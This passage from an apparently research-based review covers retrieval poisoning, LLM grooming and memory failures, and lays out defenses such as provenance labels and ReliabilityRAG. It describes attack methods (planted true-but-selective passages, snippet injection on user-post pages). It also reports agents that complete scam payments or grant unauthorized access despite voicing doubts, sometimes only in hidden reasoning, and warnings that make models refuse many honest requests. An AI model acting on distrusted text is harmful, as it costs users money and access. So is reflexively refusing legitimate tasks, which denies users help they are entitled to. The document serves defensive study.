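### Repeated text and separate sources

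In *Whose Facts Win?*, repetition alone could change a model's answer, which seems to conflict with the SearchGEO result. The 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested normally preferred a fact from a government agency to a conflicting one from a social media user. The researchers then added support for the social media version in three ways and measured how far the answer probabilities moved.

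| Support for the social media version | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 |

With two tables, all 13 models switched to the social media version, even when both tables came from one user. When a single table named two users, they still preferred the government's version. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared rather than to how many people were behind it. Telling them to assess the sources and disregard repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preference.

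Differences in design could explain why extra copies mattered in Schuster and colleagues' experiment but not in SearchGEO. Schuster and colleagues made the models choose between two invented facts without reasoning first, so the models had little other basis for choosing. The repeated version also accounted for two thirds of the evidence. In SearchGEO, the copies were three of ten results, and the model could search again, use its own knowledge or recommend a different product. The two studies also used different models, and no experiment has varied these conditions one at a time.

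The disagreement matters little to an attacker, because rewording a page takes almost no effort and distinct pages worked in SearchGEO. It matters more to builders, because removing duplicates would address the weakness that Schuster and colleagues found but would leave all three pages of a forged consensus in place.

### True statements that mislead

Pages that agree can mislead even when everything in them is true. If ten trials tested the burn gel and three favored it, an attacker could publish five accurate articles about those three. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, automated this kind of attack for open-ended questions with more than one reasonable answer.

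The attacker first has a language model write eight passages with different views on a question, and converts each into a vector. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the direction in which the eight vectors differ most. This direction tends to run from one side of the debate to the other. A passage's polarization score is its position along that direction:

score(d) = u · E(d)

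Here E(d) is the vector for passage d and u is the direction. The attacker picks the passage with the most extreme score and tells the model to write up to ten factually correct variations of it.

Wu and Saxena added these passages to a collection of 4,662 Wikipedia pages and asked 452 questions, retrieving five passages for each. When they planted five passages, these made up more than 90% of those retrieved. They instructed the models to think critically, then measured how far the attack moved the answers' scores, as a percentage of the scores' average distance from zero without an attack. The shift was between 115% and 203% for Llama-3-8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1, depending on the model and the side the attacker favored. A single planted passage shifted the scores by 36% to 100%.

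An automatic fact-checker rated the attack passages as more accurate than the ordinary pages. Of the sentences it could check, it rated 73% to 79% as supported in the attack passages and 63% in the ordinary pages. It made mistakes on both, and the researchers didn't separately confirm that every planted sentence was true, but this kind of check gave no warning of the attack. Checking the tone would reveal little either, since the passages were written to read naturally.

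Existing methods that favor variety among the retrieved passages reduced the planted share to between 21% and 23% when the attacker added five passages. But without an attack, they also cut the share of relevant passages among the five retrieved from 64% to about 35%. The problem is what the passages leave out, which a judge that sees one passage at a time cannot notice. Milgrom's buyer could correct for a salesman's selective evidence only if he knew how much evidence there was.

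True statements can also be arranged to suggest something they don't establish. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, had a model select accurate fragments of news about six public events and arrange them into social media posts, which coordinated accounts published in a simulated feed. In one example, the posts placed a police officer at the start of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack and later reported the officer's death. A model that read them concluded that the officer was the first victim, which no post had said.

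Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of 1,090 such rumors. Some of the rumors may be true, so the figure measures how often models accepted a claim without sufficient evidence. Acceptance depended on how the posts were arranged. On the *Charlie Hebdo* rumors, it was 77.0% with the full method and 26.8% when a single prompt produced the posts.

Asking several models did little to help. When five copies of a model read the same posts and voted, the majority still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumors, depending on the group of models. A judge that saw the posts and all five reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. Because all five copies relied on the same posts, their agreement was not independent evidence that the rumors were true.

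### Networks of sites that feed chatbots

The best-known suspected case of large-scale planting is the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) audited ten leading AI tools for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, and reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* that the tools repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They suggested that the sites were flooding the web so that chatbots would pick up the claims in training or through search, a tactic now called LLM grooming.

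Later work has cast doubt on that figure. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticizes the audit for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. Its own test in April 2025 gave four chatbots the same 13 prompts several times. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning. Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions that reputable outlets hadn't covered, a gap researchers call a data void.

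A much larger study found similarly low rates. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were drawn from the propaganda, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. Models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news far more often.

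Open state media may now matter more than the covert Pravda network. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, covers 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network made up only 1% of those citations. The answers were generally factual, and the researchers attribute the difference between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. The hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't explain all of these citations.

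Rates are much higher when researchers deliberately look for data voids. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the disinformation research organization GDI, covers questions about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures include answers that attributed the claim or disputed it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%.

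The results of a study by the research group Demos fell between these extremes. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported claims from a single Russian propaganda outlet, and 52% refuted them.

Most of the variation probably comes from which questions each study asked and what it counted as a failure. Only GDI compared a chatbot's answers with and without Russian-aligned sites in its search results. Because GDI blocked many sites at once, we can't tell from its comparison how much the large number of sites matters. In a data void, one page might be enough, as it was for the hot dog ranking.

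In one of its questions, GDI asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a town in Ukraine. GDI says it had not. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from an unqualified yes to a statement that no evidence existed. Claude repeated the Russian claim but added that it had found no independent confirmation, only reports from Russian state media quoting the defense ministry. Claude was able to trace these agreeing reports to one origin because they named their source.

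GDI blocked 191 Russian-aligned sites from Claude's searches, which reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to 1. The number of answers that agreed with the contested claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13 of 34), but the sample was too small to show whether blocking helps.

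## When a model distrusts a text and acts on it anyway

A correct credibility judgment protects nobody unless it changes what the system does next. A chatbot that adds a caveat to a doubtful claim, as Claude did about Volnoye, at least lets the reader take the doubt into account. The problem is harder for an assistant that can send payments or submit forms, because expressing doubt while sending a payment doesn't reverse it.

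*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on notices they distrust. It paired each of 196 false notices with a genuine notice from the same fictional organization. Of the false notices, 79 asked for credentials or payments, much like ordinary scams, and the other 117 concerned logistics, such as schedules, locations and procedures.

In each trial, a model read a notice and rated its credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, a user then asked it to do what the notice called for. The model could use simulated tools to submit web forms, send payments, message contacts and add calendar events. One notice claimed that a bank had locked the user's account, and the user asked the model to enter the account number and a one-time code on a web page. The researchers counted an action as harmful if the model issued a complete tool call with the harmful details.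 They also ran the test without the rating question.

| Model | Harmful actions, no rating question | Harmful actions, rating first | Harmful actions on notices rated 3 or lower | Legitimate actions completed, rating first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 99% |
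| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 89% |

All five models often acted on notices they had rated 3 or lower, from 27% of the time for Gemini-3.6-Flash to 99% for Qwen3-14B. Gemini, the newest, did best by a wide margin. The other four are small open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, so their rates are weak evidence about leading systems.

Four of the five models were more likely to take the harmful action when they gave the text a higher rating, but the kind of action seems to have mattered more. Gemini refused every harmful request involving credentials or payments but carried out 48% of the logistics requests, even though it rated those notices only 1.70 on average. The four open-weight models carried out 93% to 99% of the logistics requests, and their ratings didn't predict which ones they carried out.

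Some of these actions are easy to defend. A model can't verify whether a fictional university has moved a deadline, and a user who asks for a calendar entry may reasonably expect one. The scoring also didn't distinguish a model that acted silently from one that acted and warned the user.

Removing the rating question raised harmful actions by an average of 15 percentage points, with increases of 27 points for credentials and payments and 7 for logistics. Asking a model to rate a text therefore protects users somewhat, even though the model often disregards its own answer. Repeating the model's rating to it before it acted reduced harmful actions by a further 16 points on average. A builder who tests an assistant with the rating question and then deploys it without one will overestimate its safety.

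### The user's request and the look of the notice

Much of the gap between rating and action comes from obedience to the user. In another test, the user forwarded the message with the necessary details and asked the assistant to handle it as it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level. On notices the models had rated 3 or lower, the rate fell from 67% to 27%, and Gemini's overall rate fell from 28% to 1%. Legitimate actions declined by a similar proportion, so the models were acting less often overall but were no better at telling the notices apart.

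Changing the look of a notice had much less effect. Kanaan and colleagues had GPT-4o add spelling mistakes, generic greetings and urgent capital letters to 395 attacks without changing their claims or requests. The average rating fell by 0.96 points, but the rate of harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Even when a model rated the rewritten notice 1 or 2, it carried out the harmful action 64.6% of the time. An attacker targeting such a system has little need to polish the text, because a user's request can lead the model to act on even a crude scam.

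The gap also appeared with real material. The researchers adapted 104 false claims from fact-checking archives and 100 scam text messages to the same tools. The four open-weight models acted on 65% to 99% of the attacks they had rated 3 or lower. Gemini acted on 40% of the fact-checked claims it distrusted but only 4% of the text messages it distrusted.

### Agents that name the risk and continue

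Newer models show the same pattern on scam websites. For *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and 53 legitimate ones, then gave six web agents ordinary tasks such as booking a rental. Every scam site showed a sign of the fraud before the final step, because the researchers added one where the original pages had none. The agents still completed the final step, such as a payment, on from 11% of the scam sites with GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

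When the researchers asked the same agents directly whether a site was a scam, they identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. The two tests used different instructions, so an agent that identified a scam when asked may not have recognized it during the task. The agents' records from the task are better evidence. In 220 of the 492 cases (45%) in which an agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk on the site before the final step. For example, one agent made a 200-ruble payment after noting that the site required it to release a 100-ruble bonus.

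Agents that expressed concern and continued gave the user's request as their reason in 317 of 354 cases. Some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. In 164 of the 220 cases, the concern appeared only in the agent's reasoning, so a monitor that read only its messages would have missed it.

As with Gemini, the type of action made a large difference. Agents went ahead with 28% of scams that involved payments but only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

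Forged signs of trustworthiness apparently did little to persuade these agents. When Wu and colleagues removed the fabricated reviews, seals and team pages, the agents fell for the scams 5 points more often, though the difference was inconclusive. The forged signs may even have made some agents suspicious.

### What a warning costs

The simplest way to make a model act on its doubts is to warn it first. Kanaan and colleagues wrote a 44-word warning that messages about urgent deadlines, account verification and fees are often fraudulent, and told the model to verify such claims through an official channel before acting. The warning significantly reduced harmful actions for four of the five models but had little effect on Qwen3-14B.

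The warning cut Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also cut its legitimate actions from 89% to 48%. For Llama-3.1-8B, harmful actions fell from 75% to 53% and legitimate ones from 96% to 78%. The tradeoff was better for Gemma-2-27B, whose harmful actions fell from 72% to 52% and legitimate ones only from 99% to 92%.

Longer messages that added examples of misleading text and explained what was wrong with them worked no better than the plain warning. All of these messages made the ratings better at separating false notices from genuine ones, even for Qwen3-14B. A builder who measured only the ratings would have concluded that the messages protected every model.

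A warning's value depends heavily on how common attacks are. Suppose an assistant with Gemini's rates handles 1,000 requests based on notices, and 10 of the notices are false.

| | Harmful actions, out of 10 | Honest requests completed, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 2.9 | 881 |
| Warning | 0.7 | 475 |

The warning prevents about 2 harmful actions and blocks about 406 honest requests. That is 185 refused honest requests for each harmful action prevented, so the warning pays only if a harmful action costs more than 185 times as much as a refusal. In general:

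honest requests refused per harmful action prevented = r(1 − p) / (hp)

Here p is the share of notices that are false, r is the drop in the completion rate for honest requests, and h is the drop in the rate of harmful actions. For Gemini, r is 0.41 and h is 0.22.

The warning in ScamWorld interfered much less with legitimate tasks. It was one sentence added to the user's request, saying that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. Averaged over three models, it reduced deception by 24 points and task completion on legitimate sites by only 3. The table shows the formula's results for both warnings.

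| Share of notices or sites that are false | Refusals per harm prevented, Gemini's rates | Refusals per harm prevented, ScamWorld's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 185 | 12 |
| 10% | 17 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The two experiments differ in their models, tasks and wording, so the better result doesn't show that one warning is better written. The results probably differ partly because the scam sites displayed evidence of the fraud that an agent could find once it looked. Many of the logistics notices contained nothing to check, so a warning could only make the model more reluctant. The 3-point loss was measured on only 53 legitimate sites, so it is a rough estimate.

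The harm from an unnecessary refusal also varies. It may take the user only a few seconds if the assistant asks them to confirm, but they could miss a real deadline if it drops the task. A model can also be too suspicious when its prompt contains no warning, as Claude was in SearchGEO when it rejected a real agent system as fake.

### Training a model to refuse

Training can change the action directly. Kanaan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to refuse 249 false notices and to carry out the action requested in 249 genuine ones. As a control, they trained other copies on genuine notices alone. They then tested the models on the real attacks, which they had not used in training.

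| Model and test | Harmful actions, untrained | Harmful actions, control | Harmful actions, trained to refuse | Legitimate actions, trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.0% |

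With the rating question, training worked far better than any warning on these two models. Llama lost almost none of its usefulness, while Gemma refused about one legitimate request in six. The control copies became more willing to carry out harmful actions than the untrained models, which suggests ordinary training on tool use can weaken a model's caution.

Without the rating question, the protection was much weaker, although the training examples never included it. Llama's results also varied so much between three training runs that the improvement over the control could be due to chance. Giving the trained models a message with examples reduced harmful actions further, to 12.9% and 7.4%, but also reduced legitimate actions to 76.0% and 71.6%. The researchers advise against the combination.

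The training carried over from generated notices to real scams. But the tests used the same four tools as the training, and nobody rewrote the attacks to get past the trained models, so the results don't show how well the training would hold up with unfamiliar tools or against an adaptive attacker.

### When appearance and accuracy come apart

In the cases so far, the models' distrust was usually justified. Kanaan and colleagues also measured how well models' ratings separate different kinds of text. Three models rated genuine information only 0.38 to 0.62 points higher, on the seven-point scale, than text that other models wrote when instructed to mislead. The gap between credible news and archived false claims was much larger, at 2.09 to 2.43 points. Two of the three models rated both collections.

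When the researchers checked 150 of the generated items, they judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none demonstrably false. A model that rated most of these items as credible was therefore right, and its ratings don't show that it can't recognize machine-written misinformation. The models may also have seen the archived claims in training, along with articles debunking them. For these reasons, the researchers report a difference between two collections of text and don't claim that generated text is more deceptive.

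The generated items were mostly accurate partly because of how the researchers selected them. GPT-4o-mini scored each candidate on how believable an average reader would find it and whether people would share it, and the researchers kept the high-scoring ones, which favored plausible news reports. When they later generated notices containing a call to action, GPT-4o-mini rejected all 400 about consumer finance. Models went on to act on these rejected scams, so apparent credibility was a poor guide to which texts were dangerous.

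*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) varied appearance and accuracy separately by controlling what search agents read. For each search, a language model wrote one document to answer the query. The researchers could make the document look untrustworthy, make it irrelevant, or fill it with false statements, without changing its other qualities. Documents meant to look untrustworthy were written as clickbait and given a web address from a list of misleading sites. One of them describes Debussy's orchestral music accurately but in breathless slang. Another document looks respectable but falsely calls Debussy a Baroque composer who wrote only for the harpsichord.

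They tested 12 systems on 400 questions, half from HotpotQA and half from BrowseComp-Plus, a harder set that requires long searches. These are the averages over the 12 systems. "No answer" includes cases where a system declined to answer, used up its 100 searches or didn't answer in the required format.

| Documents the agent received | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and trustworthy in appearance | 65.8% | 19.3% | 14.9% |
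| Accurate but untrustworthy in appearance | 56.8% | 18.7% | 24.5% |
| False but trustworthy in appearance | 17.1% | 49.4% | 33.5% |

An untrustworthy appearance lowered the systems' share of correct answers by 9 points and hardly changed the number of wrong ones. Here, distrust only kept the systems from using accurate information. When false documents looked respectable, about half of all answers were wrong.

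The averages combine two different kinds of failure. Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter open model trained to search, was barely affected by how documents looked. It answered 80.2% of questions correctly with good documents and 79.0% with the clickbait versions, but 89.5% of its answers were wrong when the documents were false. GPT-5-mini at its highest reasoning setting was far more cautious, and only 8.2% of its answers were wrong with false documents. But when accurate documents looked untrustworthy, its correct answers fell from 63.2% to 33.0%, mostly because it kept searching until it ran out of searches.

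That behavior would make sense on the open web, where another search might find a better source. Several systems responded to untrustworthy documents by naming specific sources or sites in their queries, which is a first step toward lateral reading. In this experiment, every further search returned another document of the same kind.

The experiment included no false documents that looked untrustworthy, so it can't show how much a respectable appearance contributed to the wrong answers. The agents also didn't receive several documents at once to compare. When each document had an even chance of being false, the agents answered 47.5% of questions correctly on average. An agent that searched repeatedly could notice that the accurate documents agreed while the false ones didn't, but an attacker would remove that advantage by planting matching pages.

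Rousseau and colleagues sampled 15,400 steps of the agents' reasoning and looked for stated doubts about the documents. Some agents expressed doubts much more often than others, but doing so did not clearly lead to better final answers.

### How memory removes the doubt

A doubt can also disappear before the system acts. An agent that works over many sessions can't reread everything, so memory software uses a language model to condense conversations into short statements that the agent retrieves later. These statements may leave out who made a claim and how confidently.

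Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, demonstrated this with two memory products, mem0 and LangMem. While complaining about a broken coffee machine, a user mentioned that a colleague named Alice had "made admin last Friday". Alice actually had only viewer access. Mem0 stored the remark as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." An agent that controlled access to files then treated the statement as fact and granted requests that Alice had no right to make.

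The remark was casual but unhedged, so this example mostly shows the loss of the speaker and the setting. A smaller test of a third product, Zep, used explicit hedges. Zep turned a rumor of a promotion into a fact for 11 of 12 people, but never did so when the original said "probably".

Kwon tested which details influence the agent by putting differently worded versions of the false claim directly into the prompts of five models. The table shows how often the models granted access they should have refused. The mix of requests limited how high this rate could go, so the differences between wordings matter more than the rates themselves.

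| Wording of the false claim | Requests wrongly granted, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81% |
| Plain statement attributed to a "system of record" | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 68–81% |
| "Probably" | 0–40% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0–40% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0–1% |

Most hedges made the models more careful, which is why losing them is dangerous, but "reportedly" did not. In a separate analysis of the models' stated reasons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted access on a "reportedly" claim in 19 cases. It mentioned the doubt in 18 of them but went ahead anyway, as the web agents did. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B never mentioned the doubt.

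This failure can happen without an attacker. In some of Kwon's test sessions, the promotion was real, but somebody revoked it in a later conversation that the memory software never received. The agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

Builders can tell the software to keep hedges. In Kwon's test, such an instruction reduced wrong grants based on hearsay from 45% to 10% and still let the agent act on confident, legitimate statements. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) compared two ways of recording a doubt, in brackets after the claim or in a separate field labeled "certainty". A model had to compress eight notes into 25 words or fewer. Doubts in brackets survived 14.4% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 40.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using a labeled field raised those rates to 30.3% and 56.1%. These limits were deliberately severe, and under looser ones the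 strongest model kept every doubt in either form.

Preserving hedges does little against an attacker, who can write without them. A record of who made the claim is harder to fake. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo et al., 2026) tested memory systems on pairs of conversations containing the same claim. The user stated the claim in one conversation, while in the other it came from a source such as an outside report and the user never endorsed it. In 48 of the 49 combinations of seven models and seven sets of instructions for writing memories, the system sometimes stored an unendorsed claim as though it had more authority than its source allowed. The remaining combination avoided the mistake only because it stored none of those claims.

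When the researchers gave models such memories without source labels, the models took an unauthorized action 50.3% of the time on average. Zhan and colleagues then built a complete system that stored each memory with a label showing whether the supporting message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. Unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0%, and the share of legitimate tasks completed stayed about the same, at 40.0% compared with 39.7%. The label comes from the system's record of the conversation, which the researchers assume an attacker can't alter.

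General suspicion worked much less well. When Kwon told the access agent that its memory was unreliable and that it should refer any decision that relied on the memory to a person, the wrong grants stopped. But the agent also referred every request when the memory was correct, so it no longer made any decisions. Kwon then gave three of the models an official directory of access levels and told them to check the memory against it. The models denied the unauthorized requests, granted the legitimate ones and referred none to a person. The directory was accurate by design, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who can also write to it.

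## Signals that the author of a text cannot write

In Kwon's test, an official directory protected the access agent because the person who made the false claim couldn't edit the directory. The table compares seven other signals that come from someone besides the text's author.

| Signal | Who produces it | What a forger has to do | What it shows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated domain or account | The web's address system, a mail server or a platform | Take over the domain or account | Which site or account the text came from | Stolen accounts, lookalike names, sites that publish strangers' posts |
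| Digital signature | The holder of a secret key | Steal the key or trick the device that holds it | The signed parts have not changed since signing | The signer can be wrong or dishonest |
| Archive date | An archive that saved a copy | Publish early or break into the archive | The text existed by that date | Old pages can be false, and new honest ones have no history |
| Search rank and links | A search engine and the owners of other sites | Build or buy links, or post on a page that already ranks well | The search engine favors the page, and other sites link to it | Search engine optimization, topics with few competing pages |
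| Source rating | An outside reviewer | Deceive the reviewer or take over a rated site | The publisher's record | Unrated sites, mistakes by good publishers |
| Access control on a private collection | The collection's administrator | Get an account that can add documents | An approved person added the document | Insiders' mistakes, text copied from the web, gaps in coverage |
| Check against a database, calculation or primary record | The keeper of the record, or the system that calculates | Alter the record | Whether the claim matches the record | Wrong records, claims that no record covers |

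Only the last signal bears directly on whether a claim is true, so a page can do well on the other six and still contain bad advice about burns.

### Signatures and dates

Software signs a file by computing a short code from the file's contents and signing that code with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the signed contents have changed. The best-known system for images and video is content credentials, a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A credential can record when an image was made, which camera or program made it, and whether anyone edited it.

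A valid signature ties these records to a key but doesn't certify that they are true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains. If a hospital signed a page that wrongly recommended ice for burns, the signature would still be valid. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that attackers can exploit people's trust in provenance.

A missing signature is weak evidence that a text is forged. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), credentials may disappear when someone takes a screenshot, so their absence doesn't establish where a file came from. Suppose 2% of honest pages and no forged ones carry a known publisher's signature. An unsigned page then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 1, so the missing signature hardly changes the odds that the page is honest. An attacker can therefore publish unsigned text without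 raising much suspicion.

Current signatures are also easier to abuse than their cryptography suggests. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that C2PA's specifications and tools failed to meet the standard's own security goals. The researchers replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and the checking tools showed the new date without a warning. They also changed the location stored in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without invalidating its signature.

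A photographer used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid. Genuine files can also fail. A signed image from the Arizona Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

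Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, demonstrated that someone who takes full control of an Android phone can have it sign any file as a photograph, so a forger may not need to steal a key. Ready-made tools for taking control of fully updated Pixel phones were already public. Better software could fix some of these problems, but even a perfect signature would prove only where a file came from.

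An archive date is weaker evidence of origin, but it helps against a sudden campaign. If an independent archive saved a page in 2015, nobody wrote that copy to influence a chatbot this month. The date printed on the page doesn't help, because the author chose it. Archive dates also have limits, since a patient attacker can publish early and even an honest page about a drug released last month can't have a long history.

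### Rank, ratings and closed collections

Search rank depends partly on what other sites do. A search engine can count links, as PageRank does. It can also start from a small set of pages that people have vetted and spread trust outward through their links, which lowers the rank of sites far from those pages. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) argues that search engines have spent more than two decades making their results hard to manipulate.

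Many companies still pay to manipulate these signals. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that the conventional search engine optimization industry is worth more than $80 billion a year. The effort required varies by topic. Thomas Germain needed only one page to top the hot dog ranking because almost nobody else had written about the topic.

A source rating reflects a reviewer's opinion of a publisher, which an attacker can't change by rewriting a page. A private collection goes further by limiting who can add documents. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the tradeoff between a curated collection, which can't cover every question, and open search, which finds material of uneven quality on almost anything.

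*Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) presents a compromise in which the system searches official websites first, then a curated set of common questions, and community posts only if the earlier searches find no good match. This keeps strangers' posts out of most answers, but the system still relies on them when official sources don't answer the question, which is when an attacker's post has the least competition.

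All of these signals put new or obscure honest sources at a disadvantage. Suppose a small clinic is the first to report that a new burn gel causes rashes. Its page has few inbound links, no rating, no archive history and no place in a closed collection, so it looks much like an attacker's new site. A system that waits for such sources to build a record may miss an early warning.

### Checking the claim

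A direct check avoids some of this unfairness because it tests the claim, regardless of who made it. If a page says that a dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram comes to 300 milligrams for a 20-kilogram child, a calculator will show that the correct total is 200. To check whether 10 milligrams per kilogram is safe, the system needs a medical reference that the page's author can't edit.

For many facts, the system first has to find the original record. *LaunderBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports Veramoor was founded in 1204 because that date is on every page. Counting the pages would suggest strong agreement, but their citations lead back to one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing, and no record supports the date. Several strong models in the benchmark avoided this mistake.

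### Strangers' posts on trusted sites

An authenticated domain shows which site published a text but not who wrote it. Zhang and colleagues exploited this by looking for pages that research agents retrieved repeatedly. Each of three agents retrieved at least one page of user posts for two or more related questions in at least 10 of 11 topics. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions.

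For each topic and agent, the researchers picked the most frequently retrieved page that the public could write on and added about 13 words to its search snippet. They made the change in their test system, not on the live web. The agents received the altered snippet in 57% to 76% of runs. Of the reports from those runs, 38% to 51% named the attacker's invented product or business, or 22% to 37% of all reports.

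Planted text still affected the reports when it was a small part of a long discussion. In a second test, the team added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, targeting three pages per topic. The planted text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but when an agent received it, 30% to 53% of the resulting reports named the invented entity. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the reports, and a newer model might be less susceptible.

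Established sites don't always catch false posts quickly. One editor wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history for the Chinese Wikipedia, and they went unnoticed for more than a decade.

Blocking eight sites that host user posts stopped the attack but reduced the number of pages one agent retrieved per question from 12.5 to 10.2. The average quality score of its reports fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers caution that their measures weren't sensitive to the loss of first-hand experience. For a question about canceling a cable subscription, other customers may be the best source.

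Commercial agents differ greatly in how often they cite such pages, which made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. These figures don't show how often attacks can fool either system, because the researchers couldn't test any.

### A channel the text cannot imitate

A signal loses its value if a text's author can imitate it. Suppose a system writes "Source: verified" above each page it has authenticated and puts everything into one prompt. The forged burn page can include the same words, and the model can't reliably tell which line came from the system.

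Marking a source as trusted or untrusted can affect a model's choices. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tested this with a statement that argued against a particular action, changing only the marker and keeping the statement the same. On average, marking the source as trusted rather than untrusted reduced the odds of that action by a further factor of about 3.2, and all four models showed an effect in the same direction.

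In other settings, models barely respond to genuine labels. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), a search tool returned corrupted results with a reliability label, which the models were instructed to consider. Gemma-4-31B adopted 68.4% of the results labeled "high" and 63.6% of those labeled "low". *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) reports that reversing every confidence score in the retrieved material did not affect accuracy.

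Attackers can copy a label, and the model may ignore a real one. Software outside the model can solve both problems by keeping each document's origin in a separate record and using that record to exclude documents, choose among them or block an action. The software ignores any claim of verification in the document itself. The memory system that Zhan and colleagues built, for example, took its labels from the record of who sent each message.

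### How ReliabilityRAG chooses documents

ReliabilityRAG, a different method from ReliableRAG, combines search rank with a check for contradictions. Shen and colleagues assume that an attacker who wants a particular false answer can replace a limited number k′ of the k retrieved documents with any text, but that reaching the higher ranks is harder.

The method has four steps:

1. A model answers the question separately from each document. The system drops documents that lead to the answer "I don't know".
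2. A natural language inference model compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other.
3. The system draws a graph with one point per document and a line between any two whose answers contradict each other with a probability of at least 0.5.
4. It finds the largest set of documents with no lines between them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set, and gives only those documents to the answering model.

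In the burn case, the four honest pages produce the answer "no" and the forged page produces "yes". The graph has a line from the forged page to each honest one. The largest set of pages with no lines between them consists of the four honest pages, so the answering model never receives the forged page.

Rank matters only when two sets are equally large. The system then keeps the set whose top document ranks higher, comparing the next highest documents if those tie. Suppose only four pages are usable, with forged pages ranked first and fourth and honest ones second and third. The system keeps the forged pages because one of them ranks first. With a third honest page, it would keep the honest pages whatever their ranks.

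Finding the largest set can take exponential time, but 20 documents have only about a million possible subsets, which a computer can check in milliseconds. Most of the added time comes from answering the question once per document. With Mistral-7B and ten documents, the median time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

### What the guarantee assumes

If the comparison model never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the documents are forged, the method always selects exactly the honest ones. The honest documents all agree, so they form a set containing more than half of the documents. Any set of agreeing documents that includes a forged one must leave out every honest one, so it can't be as large.

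Real comparison models make mistakes. Let ε₁ be the chance of reporting a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance of missing one between an honest answer and a forged one. Shen and colleagues prove a guarantee for when at most a fifth of the documents are forged and:

ε₁ < μ / m

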